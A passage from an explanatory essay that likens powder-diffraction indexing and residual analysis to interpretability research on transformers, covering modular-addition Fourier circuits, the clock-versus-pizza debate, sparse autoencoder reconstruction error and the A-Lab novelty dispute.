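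These modules are plausible library entries because they are smaller than a whole circuit and can occur in many circuits. But Cao and colleagues present them as case studies and do not test whether removing a module makes every circuit that contains it fail. All the circuits also came from similar tasks in one model, so the result does not yet show that a module found in one model would help find its counterpart in another.

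Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. The earlier researchers took this overlap as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that some parts may recur only because every task needs them, so a useful module should also be absent from unrelated circuits.

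A shortlist can also leave out the right answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion to Xu's paper, tested which attention pattern identified the most important heads for IOI in three models with about a billion active parameters. These were previous-token heads in Pythia, heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in OLMo, and heads that copy the correct name to the end in OLMoE. Across four tasks and the three models, no two task-model combinations had both the same leading pattern and the same size of effect. A library entry for IOI would therefore need to list all three patterns as starting points, and if none of the matching heads proved necessary, the researcher would have to search the rest of the model.

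## Indexing an unknown pattern, in crystals and in networks

When no library entry matches a powder pattern, an analyst can still try to find the unit cell of the unknown substance. The peak positions depend only on the cell, so the analyst can often work back from them to the cell. Crystallographers call this indexing, after the whole-number indices h, k and l that the analyst assigns to each peak. It can succeed because at most six constants fix the positions of hundreds of peaks. Indexing a network would similarly need a short rule that generates many features.

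### The equations

The analyst first calculates Q = 1/d² from the spacing d of each peak. For any crystal,

Q(hkl) = Ah² + Bk² + Cl² + Dkl + Ehl + Fhk

The constants A to F depend only on the edges and angles of the cell. A cell with no symmetry needs all six. Dmitienko's *Indexing and Space Group Determination* lists the formulas for simpler shapes. An orthorhombic cell, a box with three different edges, needs three constants, because Q is h²/a² + k²/b² + l²/c². A tetragonal cell, with two equal edges, needs two, and a cube needs one.

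If the analyst knew h, k and l for six suitable peaks, they could find the constants by solving six linear equations. But each peak adds three unknowns, and *Automatic Indexing of Powder Diagrams* points out that the unknowns always outnumber the equations. The problem is solvable in practice because h, k and l must be whole numbers and are usually small for the peaks at the lowest angles.

### A cubic example

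Suppose that the first six peaks have spacings of 4.00, 2.83, 2.31, 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63 ångströms. The spacings have no obvious pattern, but their Q values are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6. For a cubic unit cell, Q is (h² + k² + l²)/a², and the six smallest nonzero sums of three squares are 1 to 6, so the peaks fit a cubic cell. The first peak has Q = 0.0625, so the edge a is 1/√0.0625, or 4.00 Å.

A body-centred cube fits equally well. In a body-centred lattice, the centre of each cell is equivalent to its corners. Identical atoms at a corner and the centre contribute 1 + (−1)^(h+k+l) to the structure factor, which is zero when h + k + l is odd. The remaining reflections have h² + k² + l² equal to 2, 4, 6 and so on. With an edge √2 times longer, 5.66 Å, these values give the same six spacings.

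| d (Å) | Ratio of Q | hkl for a simple cube, edge 4.00 Å | hkl for a body-centred cube, edge 5.66 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2.83 | 2 | 110 | 200 |
| 2.31 | 3 | 111 | 211 |
| 2.00 | 4 | 200 | 220 |
| 1.79 | 5 | 210 | 310 |
| 1.63 | 6 | 211 | 222 |
| 1.51 | 7 | none | 321 |
| 1.41 | 8 | 220 | 400 |

No three whole-number squares add up to 7, so the smaller, simple cube has no peak at that ratio and its seventh peak is at 8. With a copper X-ray tube, ratios 7 and 8 fall at 61.3° and 66.0°, so a recording that stopped at 60° would not be enough to distinguish the two cells. A clear peak at 61.3° would rule out the simple cube. The absence of that peak would be weaker evidence for the simple cube, because the atoms in a cell can cancel a peak, as they do for the 111 peak of potassium chloride.

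Some lattices remain indistinguishable however far the recording goes. Any three whole numbers include two that are both even or both odd. Call these x and y, and the third z. Then

x² + y² + z² = 2[(x + y)/2]² + 2[(x − y)/2]² + z²

and both fractions are whole numbers. Every peak position of the 4.00 Å cube is therefore also one for a tetragonal cell with edges of 2.83, 2.83 and 4.00 Å, and the reverse holds too. Mighell (2004), in *Ambiguities in Powder Indexing*, describes a cubic, a tetragonal and an orthorhombic lattice that have exactly the same set of spacings. Real substances can be affected. The minerals mawsonite and chatkalite have tetragonal cells that belong to a similar set of four lattices, one of them body-centred cubic, according to Mighell (2006).

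Automatic programs regularly find candidate cells whose edges differ by a factor of √2. A list of candidates in *Ab-initio Crystal Structure Determination from Powder X-Ray Diffraction* (2026) includes one cell with edges of about 3.76, 3.76 and 19.82 Å and another with edges of 5.31, 5.31 and 19.82 Å, with misfits of 0.0003 and 0.0002 respectively. The program tries to build a complete crystal structure in each candidate, in order of priority, until one is acceptable, rather than choosing a cell from peak positions.

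### Measuring the reliability of a cell

A large enough cell fits any pattern, because its calculated lines are so crowded that every measured peak falls close to one. De Wolff (1968), in *A Simplified Criterion for the Reliability of a Powder Pattern Indexing*, explains this with lines at multiples of a single period p. An arbitrary p leaves an average discrepancy of p/4, so a smaller p always seems to fit better. If the true period is 1, periods of ½ and ⅓ fit just as closely.

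De Wolff therefore compares the actual discrepancy with the one expected from a wrong cell that has equally many lines. Real lines are unevenly spaced, and a peak is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, which raises the expected discrepancy from a quarter of the average gap to half. His figure of merit for the first 20 indexed peaks is

M₂₀ = Q₂₀ / (2ε̄N₂₀)

Here Q₂₀ is the Q value of the twentieth peak, N₂₀ is the number of different lines the cell predicts up to Q₂₀, and ε̄ is the average discrepancy in Q.

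For one form of cadmium hydroxide, the correct cell predicts 25 lines, with an average discrepancy of 0.00040. A program that could not handle the substance's true symmetry found an orthorhombic cell with a discrepancy of 0.00044, almost as small, but that cell predicts 310 lines. M₂₀ is 18 for the correct cell and 1.5 for the orthorhombic one.

From cases like this, de Wolff concluded that an M₂₀ above 10, with no more than two unexplained peaks, means the cell is substantially correct. He considered values below 6 doubtful and those below 3 hardly significant. These thresholds come from experience and have limits. For one lithium borate, the correct cell scored 5.3 and a completely unrelated one scored 5.4. The wrong cell failed to explain the strongest peak, but M₂₀ uses only peak positions, so the peak's strength didn't affect the score. For the same reason, M₂₀ can't distinguish between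 lattices with identical spacings. *Lattice Symmetry and Identification* cites such lattices as a warning against treating a figure of merit as proof.

### Searching for the cell

Le Bail (2004), in *Monte Carlo indexing with McMaille*, names ITO, TREOR and DICVOL as the most frequently used programs and repeats the usual advice to try all three, because they fail in different cases. ITO searches for groups of peaks that could fit a two-dimensional lattice, then combines two such lattices into a three-dimensional one. TREOR assigns small trial values of h, k and l to the first few peaks, solves for the constants and checks the remaining peaks.

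DICVOL divides the possible cells into ranges and discards every range that cannot explain the measurements. In the cubic example, an edge between 4.2 and 4.6 Å would put the first line at a spacing in the same range and the second between 2.97 and 3.25 Å. Neither line could be the peak at 4.00 Å, so the program drops the whole range. It halves the remaining ranges and tests each half, repeating this until the ranges are very narrow.

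Le Bail's program, McMaille, generates cells at random, testing up to 20,000 cubic cells a second, or 6,000 cells without symmetry. It treats the measured peaks as wider than they are, so that a roughly correct cell scores well, and then improves promising cells by small random changes. In its tests, the search worked best when it accepted about 15% of the changes that did not improve the fit, because this helped it escape false solutions.

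Machine learning can supply a starting point for indexing. Hofgard, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants*, argue that the usual edges and angles are a poor target for a neural network, because those of the conventional cell can change abruptly when the lattice is slightly distorted. They trained a network to predict a description that changes smoothly with the lattice, and then calculated the cell from it. This reduced the average error in the edges from 11.08% to 2.43%. An error of that size would still move the sixth peak of the cubic example by about 1.5°, so a search is still needed, though the prediction can narrow it.

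Impurities are harder to handle here than in search/match, since the analyst has no reference pattern to subtract. A program can leave a few peaks unexplained, but this also lets more wrong cells through. Le Bail tested the program McMaille with impurities that supplied less than 15% of the total intensity. It generally ranked the correct cell first if impurities accounted for less than 35% of the peaks. Between 35% and 50%, it sometimes still found the cell but usually ranked it lower.

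Indexing two unknown phases at once worked only when the cells were fairly symmetrical, there were at least 30 peaks, and both the peaks and the intensity were divided roughly equally between the phases. Le Bail recommends preparing the sample under different conditions instead, so that changes in intensity show which peaks belong together. Even for a pure sample, *Strategies in Structure Determinations* advises against fully trusting any proposed cell until the analyst has solved and refined the structure.

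### Sharp peaks in a small network

A close counterpart in networks comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised the 30% of pairs in its training data, and learned to add the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through that data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

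The network has an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, for each input from 0 to 112. Each of the 128 positions therefore gives a sequence of 113 values, which Nanda and colleagues split into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength. Chance would not produce such peaks, because if the embedding consisted of independent Gaussian numbers, the squared strength of each frequency would be the sum of the squares of 256 random numbers and would typically differ from the average by only about 9%.

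Later parts of the network used five of the six frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. From the weights and activations, the researchers worked out the following algorithm, with w = 2πk/113 for each frequency k:

1. The embeddings represent the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP block calculate cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the sine in a similar way.
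3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency would hardly distinguish it from some wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full cycle of 113. The other four frequencies give −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, the total is about 1.4 for the wrong answer and 5 for the right one. Similarly, many unit cells can explain a single diffraction peak, but few can explain twenty.

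This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Interventions provided stronger evidence, since removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. The sixth peak in the embedding was therefore real but apparently unimportant, so even a sharp peak does not prove that the network uses that frequency.

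The network also resembles a powder mixture, since five periodic signals share the same embedding. These signals are easier to separate than two unknown crystal phases, because the product of two waves with different whole-number frequencies sums to zero over all 113 inputs. The separation works only because the researchers knew which inputs to compare and in what order.

### The clock and the pizza

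Networks with the same embedding spectrum can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59. Both arranged the inputs in circles. The one with ordinary attention seemed to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other, whose attention weights were fixed, used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

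The clock adds two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza averages two points on the circle, and the midpoint lies inside it, like a topping on a pizza. On a clock face with 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4, so the network must treat opposite directions as the same answer, and an absolute value is enough for that. But 5 and 11 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction at all. For each frequency, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

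clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza's score depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance". They calculated the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference, averaged this over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

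Keeping only one circle of the embedding reduced the pizza network's accuracy to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

A good fit does not identify the algorithm. On one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap for artificial scores generated from each formula, with each algorithm's waves explaining 81% of the variance in the other's scores. The clock formula's 81% follows from the extra factor in the pizza formula, which has an average of 2/π and a mean square of ½. Replacing that factor with a constant still explains (2/π)²/½, or 81%, of the variance. As with two cells that share most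 of their diffraction lines, the useful evidence is what only one of the formulas explains.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They group the neurons of the first MLP layer by frequency and describe the signal that reaches each neuron as

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t)

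where s and t are offsets that the network learns. If s equals t in every neuron of a group, two numbers determine the signals to the whole group: cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of a point in a disc, as in the pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the group needs all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

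Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group, even in the supposed clock. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. The torus appeared in a different design, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them or passing them through attention. The researchers conclude that the original clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

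Their argument concerns the signals that enter the first layer of neurons, but the two published networks still differ in how strongly their final scores depend on the difference between the inputs. Whether they use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, for example, had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, which makes them clocks by the older test. But they have separate weights for the two inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would expect that design to produce a torus.

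In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the common algorithm at a higher level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine it modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders of 3 and 10. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron responds to them with similar strength. Several frequencies together leave only one answer that fits them all.

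This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it chooses m of them at random for a modulus n, then with probability ρ the correct answer beats every other by at least δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For a 90% chance of a margin of 0.2m, the formula gives 8 frequencies for n = 113 and 18 for n = 1,000,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

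McCracken and colleagues also found a common scale for neurons, comparable to plane spacings for powder patterns. Multiplying all the inputs by a suitable number, modulo n, converts a neuron of any frequency into one of frequency 1. After this conversion, neurons from a pizza network, a clock network and a simpler network had nearly the same response curves.

### Multiplication and other groups

Choosing the right scale can also reveal a pattern that seemed to be absent. Earlier work on modular multiplication, including *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), found a flat spectrum, with strength at all frequencies instead of a few sharp peaks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and showed that the spectrum was flat because the inputs were in the wrong order.

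Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, or 51 modulo 113. Nguyen arranged the embeddings by this exponent, called the discrete logarithm, and repeated the Fourier transform. The strength had been spread over the equivalent of 52.7 of the 56 frequencies, and the new order reduced this to 4.1. Of the 512 neurons, 496 now had more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency, whereas none had before.

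This step resembles replacing d by 1/d² in the cubic example. The task itself determines the order, apart from the choice of 3 as the base, and another valid base would only renumber the frequencies. If the researcher could choose any order, a smooth curve would prove little, because sorting random numbers also produces one. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes and in about 80% of the networks trained from different random starting points. Nguyen's evidence comes from spectra and activation patterns and does not include the removal experiments that Nanda and colleagues used for addition.

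Addition and multiplication modulo a prime are examples of groups, sets with an operation that one can always undo. Permutations of five objects form another group, in which the order of operations matters. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices mirrors the operation, and any representation of a finite group breaks down into basic ones called irreducible. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn some of these and score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

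ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the earlier formula. The irreducible representations take the place of h, k and l. The list of possible representations is finite and known in advance. For example, the group of 120 permutations of five objects has seven.

According to McCracken and colleagues, later work by Stander and colleagues contradicted this account. They found that networks trained on permutations under the same conditions used cosets, which divide a group into equal blocks. For example, putting together the permutations that send the fifth object to the same place gives five blocks of 24. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from a spectrum, because a neuron that responds to one of these blocks also has all its strength in just two irreducible representations. McCracken and colleagues regard cosets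 as a special case of the approximate groupings they found for addition, and leave a common algorithm for all groups as a conjecture to test.

### Numbers and dates in language models

A language model trained on ordinary text has no single task with such a clear structure, but some of its subject matter is periodic. Weekdays repeat every seven days and the last digits of whole numbers repeat every ten numbers, so circular features would be natural there. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which several SAE features together seem to reconstruct one multi-dimensional feature. It also cites studies that found latitude, longitude and years of birth and death represented along straight directions. These directions can be useful for reading off a number, but they have no period to index.

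A ring of dates does not by itself establish a Fourier rule. If the similarity between a model's representations of two dates depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, each row of the similarity table is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal axes of any such table are sines and cosines. If similarity also falls steadily with distance, the first pair of axes that varies between dates completes one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other gives a ring. Any representation in which nearby dates resemble one another evenly throughout the year would therefore produce a ring, whether or not the model does arithmetic with it. The twelve month-related features that reproduced a ring of dates in an embedding model are consistent with this simpler explanation.

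The circles in the modular-addition network are harder to explain by similarity, because at frequency 14 the neighbouring inputs 0 and 1 are 45° apart, while 0 and 8 are only 3° apart. For dates, a researcher could rotate the activation by the angle of one month and check whether the model's answer to a question such as "what is two months after March?" also moves by one month. If this happened for every starting month, it would be good evidence that the model uses the circle to calculate.

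### Parallelograms among features

Li and colleagues looked for another kind of regularity, which they call crystal structure. If one direction turns male words into female ones and another adds royalty, then "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form a parallelogram, with

woman − man ≈ queen − king

They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two differences are parallel but may have different lengths. For example, the same direction might lead from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. They calculated the differences between pairs of vectors for the language model Gemma-2-2B and grouped similar differences. Each group should contain pairs of words with the same relation.

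This search found mostly noise among SAE features. To investigate why, Li and colleagues turned to the model's activations in an early layer, using word pairs whose relations were already known. They found poor parallelograms there too, and attribute this to distractors, which are dimensions unrelated to the words' meaning. In the first layer they examined, the direction with the most variance corresponded mainly to word length.

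A simplified version shows how much damage this can do. One coordinate is the number of letters in the name, and the other rises by 1 from a country to its capital. Going from Austria to Vienna changes the coordinates by (−1, 1), and going from Switzerland to Bern changes them by (−7, 1). The two differences point 37° apart, although the relation is the same. Without the length coordinate, they are identical.

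To remove the distractors, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions where differences between relations are largest relative to the variation within each relation. This made the groups much tighter and the parallelograms much better. But the method requires labels for which pairs share a relation, so it cannot index unknown features as an analyst indexes unknown peaks. It can also make known groups look tighter than they are, so a test on relations left out of the calculation would be more convincing. The improvement was in the activations, so it suggests a reason for the noise among SAE features but does not show that those features have a hidden crystal structure.

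A parallelogram also has much less structure than a lattice. A lattice vector can be applied repeatedly, and each step reaches another equivalent point. The step from Austria to its capital, Vienna, works only once, because Vienna has no capital. Attributes that combine freely can still shorten the description somewhat, since ten independent yes-or-no attributes would generate 1,024 combinations from a starting point and ten directions.

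### Which features have a rule

Indexing is most likely to work for features that represent a quantity with a known operation, such as addition modulo 113 or the composition of permutations. From the operation, the researcher can work out how to order the inputs and which frequencies or representations are possible. In language models, calendar dates and the digits of numbers are plausible candidates, and words whose attributes combine freely may have a weaker rule.

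Most features in published SAE dictionaries have no known rule of this kind. A crystal repeats because the same group of atoms settles into the same surroundings throughout the solid. A language model is trained to predict text, and much of what helps with that is arbitrary. For example, nobody could work out from the capitals of other countries that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

Some regularity remains among SAE features. Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 of them by how often they were active in the same passages, and found that features in the same group tended to have similar directions, far more than chance would produce. One large group dealt with code and mathematics. A researcher can use this order to estimate roughly where related features lie, but a unit cell gives the exact position of the next peak.

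The multiplication network's spectrum looked flat until Nguyen reordered the inputs, which is a reason not to conclude that other rules are absent. Nguyen could get the order from the task, but nobody has suggested an operation that would turn a feature about trade tariffs into one about milkvetch.

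## Telling a new structure from a misread known one

An analyst has to rule out simpler explanations for leftover peaks before trying to index them. Yadav, Cheng and Doucet (2026) point out in *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* that extra peaks may come from impurities, the sample holder, or a real change in the main phase, such as a more ordered arrangement of its atoms. A known phase can also leave a residual if its peaks have shifted from their library positions or the fit is poor.

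The shape of the residual is a clue to its cause. A missing phase leaves extra intensity at positions the identified phases do not explain. A shifted peak leaves a dip at its library position and a hump beside it. When grains have settled in a preferred direction, the errors fall exactly on known peaks. A badly fitted background leaves a slow drift. In a crowded pattern these signs overlap, so the analyst has to test each explanation by refitting the pattern.

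### How RADAR-PD handles mismatch

Yadav and colleagues' program, RADAR-PD, automates this search for X-ray and neutron measurements. It fits the main phase, subtracts it, and looks in the library for phases that could explain the residual.

One sample of the compound LK-99 contained copper as an impurity. The library lists copper's cell edge as 3.577 ångströms, but in this sample it was about 3.616, roughly 1% longer. With a copper X-ray tube, that difference would move the strongest peak from 43.8° to 43.3°. A refinement that starts from the library value can miss the peaks and reduce the estimated amount of copper to zero. Copper's peaks would then stay in the residual and look like an unknown phase.

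RADAR-PD first compares the residual with each candidate at low resolution, using 64 bins. Both positions of the copper peak fall in the same bin, so the mismatch doesn't affect this comparison. For the 10 to 20 best candidates, the program then varies the unit cell by up to 3%, within the limits set by the crystal's symmetry, and keeps the version that fits best. It uses Rietveld refinement to determine whether to accept a phase. If it accepts one, it adds that phase to the model, recalculates the residual and searches again.

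The program found the copper in the LK-99 sample and estimated its share at 24.7% by mass, close to the published 24.1%. It also proposed a minor phase absent from the published analysis. Given only the list of elements in a mixture of four known oxides, it missed zinc oxide and reported 2.3% of a zinc chromium oxide instead. A program that keeps searching its library can therefore explain a residual with the wrong known phase.

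On 291 measured mineral patterns, RADAR-PD found the right phase in 79.7% of cases and Dara in 64.3%, as judged by a language model. Yadav and colleagues selected only minerals with a matching library entry, so the test does not measure how a program handles a phase missing from the library.

### The A-Lab dispute

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (November 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and measure the products by X-ray diffraction. According to Chemistry World (2024), they reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. They had no measured diffraction patterns for their target compounds, so they simulated patterns from computed crystal structures. Machine-learning models identified the phases in each product, and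 automated Rietveld refinement checked the result.

The computed structures were all ordered, with each element in its own set of positions. In many real crystals, two elements share one set of positions at random, which crystallographers call compositional disorder. A library that contains only ordered structures can therefore list a known disordered compound as one nobody has made.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis online soon after publication. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

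In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues published the full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They counted the problems in the analyses of the 36 products that the laboratory had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. Only one analysis had none of them, and some had several.

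| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Refined structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

The widely repeated statement that two thirds of the materials were probably known compounds in disordered form is based on the 24 products in the third row. One of them was Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted structure, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, would produce a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no peak there. Magnesium oxide, with a cell edge of 4.214 ångströms, and nickel oxide, with one of 4.172, mix in any proportion. The product's cell edge was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel.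 Leeman and colleagues therefore identified the product as a member of this well-studied series of mixed oxides.

In other cases, diffraction could not show whether the structure was new. The predicted compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ has tin and antimony in separate positions, while a compound known since the 1980s has them mixed over the same positions. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so the two compounds' patterns are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues could fit the measurement with the known compound and some tin oxide. That fit does not prove that the atoms were mixed, but it leaves no evidence for a new material.

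The laboratory's researchers later re-analysed all the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data. These changes bring the result from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, or 63%. (These 36 differ from the 36 in the critique, which left out seven products containing less than half of the target.) They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

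The correction supports the identifications better than it supports the original claim of discovery. The corrected paper states that each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only with the target included. But it counts a partially disordered version of the target as a success, and earlier chemists may already have made that disordered version. The paper still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as a target obtained after regrinding and reheating. Both sides can agree on that product's composition and still disagree about whether it is a new material.

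### Novelty depends on the library

A similar mistake happened with MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates crystal structures. Its developers reported making a disordered version of a predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, shows that this material has the same structure as a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971, which was in the reference data that MatterGen used to check for novelty.

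The two descriptions looked different partly because they placed the oxygen atom at different coordinates, (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) and (0.295, 0.705, 0). The crystal's symmetry makes these positions equivalent within the measurement error. Juelsholt refined the published pattern again and found that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the 33% that MatterGen's developers had reported. Chemists disagree about whether a new composition within a known series counts as a new material.

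Whether a structure counts as new depends on what the library contains and how much variation the comparison allows. Allowing too little makes known compounds appear new, while allowing too much hides real differences. The cell edges of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide differ by only 1%, so a program that can adjust a cell by 3%, such as RADAR-PD, could fit either entry to the peak positions of any mixture of the two.

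### What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

In a neural network, the closest counterpart to a powder residual is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), e = h − ĥ, where h is the activation and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction. Researchers often call this error "dark matter", although Shi and colleagues note that the name covers several measurements. The error can contain both structure that a sparse dictionary represents poorly and mistakes in fitting the dictionary.

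Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error is structured. For SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

e(h) ≈ Bh

On activations not used to find B, this explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, typically explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in size. The error is therefore far from random noise.

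But an error can be predictable without containing new features. If an SAE rebuilt every activation at 90% of its length, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation. The matrix would predict that error perfectly, even though the dictionary was missing no features. In powder diffraction, a scale factor that is too low similarly leaves behind a faint copy of a known pattern. Engels and colleagues checked for this kind of shrinkage and found that it didn't explain most of their result.

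They then trained new SAEs on the linearly predictable part of the error and on the remainder. The SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed its data less well and found features that were harder to interpret. This suggests that features missing from the original dictionary are mostly in the predictable part. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as SAEs grew when the number of active features was fixed, so a larger dictionary may never remove it. Both parts of the error damaged the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the remainder is not harmless noise.

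The residual also depends on the library. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, and reports that the specialised SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, with less of it linearly predictable. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a method closer to the residual search in RADAR-PD. It trains a second SAE on the errors that the first one makes on specialised text, then adds the two reconstructions. The second SAE's features are new to the first, but a different general-purpose SAE might already contain some of them.

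A missing feature may not appear in the residual at all. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), it can remain in the residual if it varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive. But labradors appear only when dogs do, so if the dictionary has a feature for dogs and none for labradors, the best dictionary of that size mixes some of the labrador direction into its dog feature, as in the earlier example of pets, cats and dogs.

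A small residual can also mislead. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. This unexplained part is only about 0.04% of the total, so the usual score hides it, much as a high background lowers R_wp.

Tests with known features confirm that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

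On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the directions or the encoder were random and restricted during training. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One restricted version was still partly trained, since each direction could turn by up to 37° from its random starting point. Even so, a new feature with a plausible label and a good score needs to be compared with such a baseline.

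### Features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers can also look for new structure by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. The usual tool is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. Each feature j has one strength fⱼ for a given input and a separate direction in each model:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^base and h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^chat

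If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Earlier researchers suggested that fine-tuning had introduced such features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of them were artefacts of the penalty used in training:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖)

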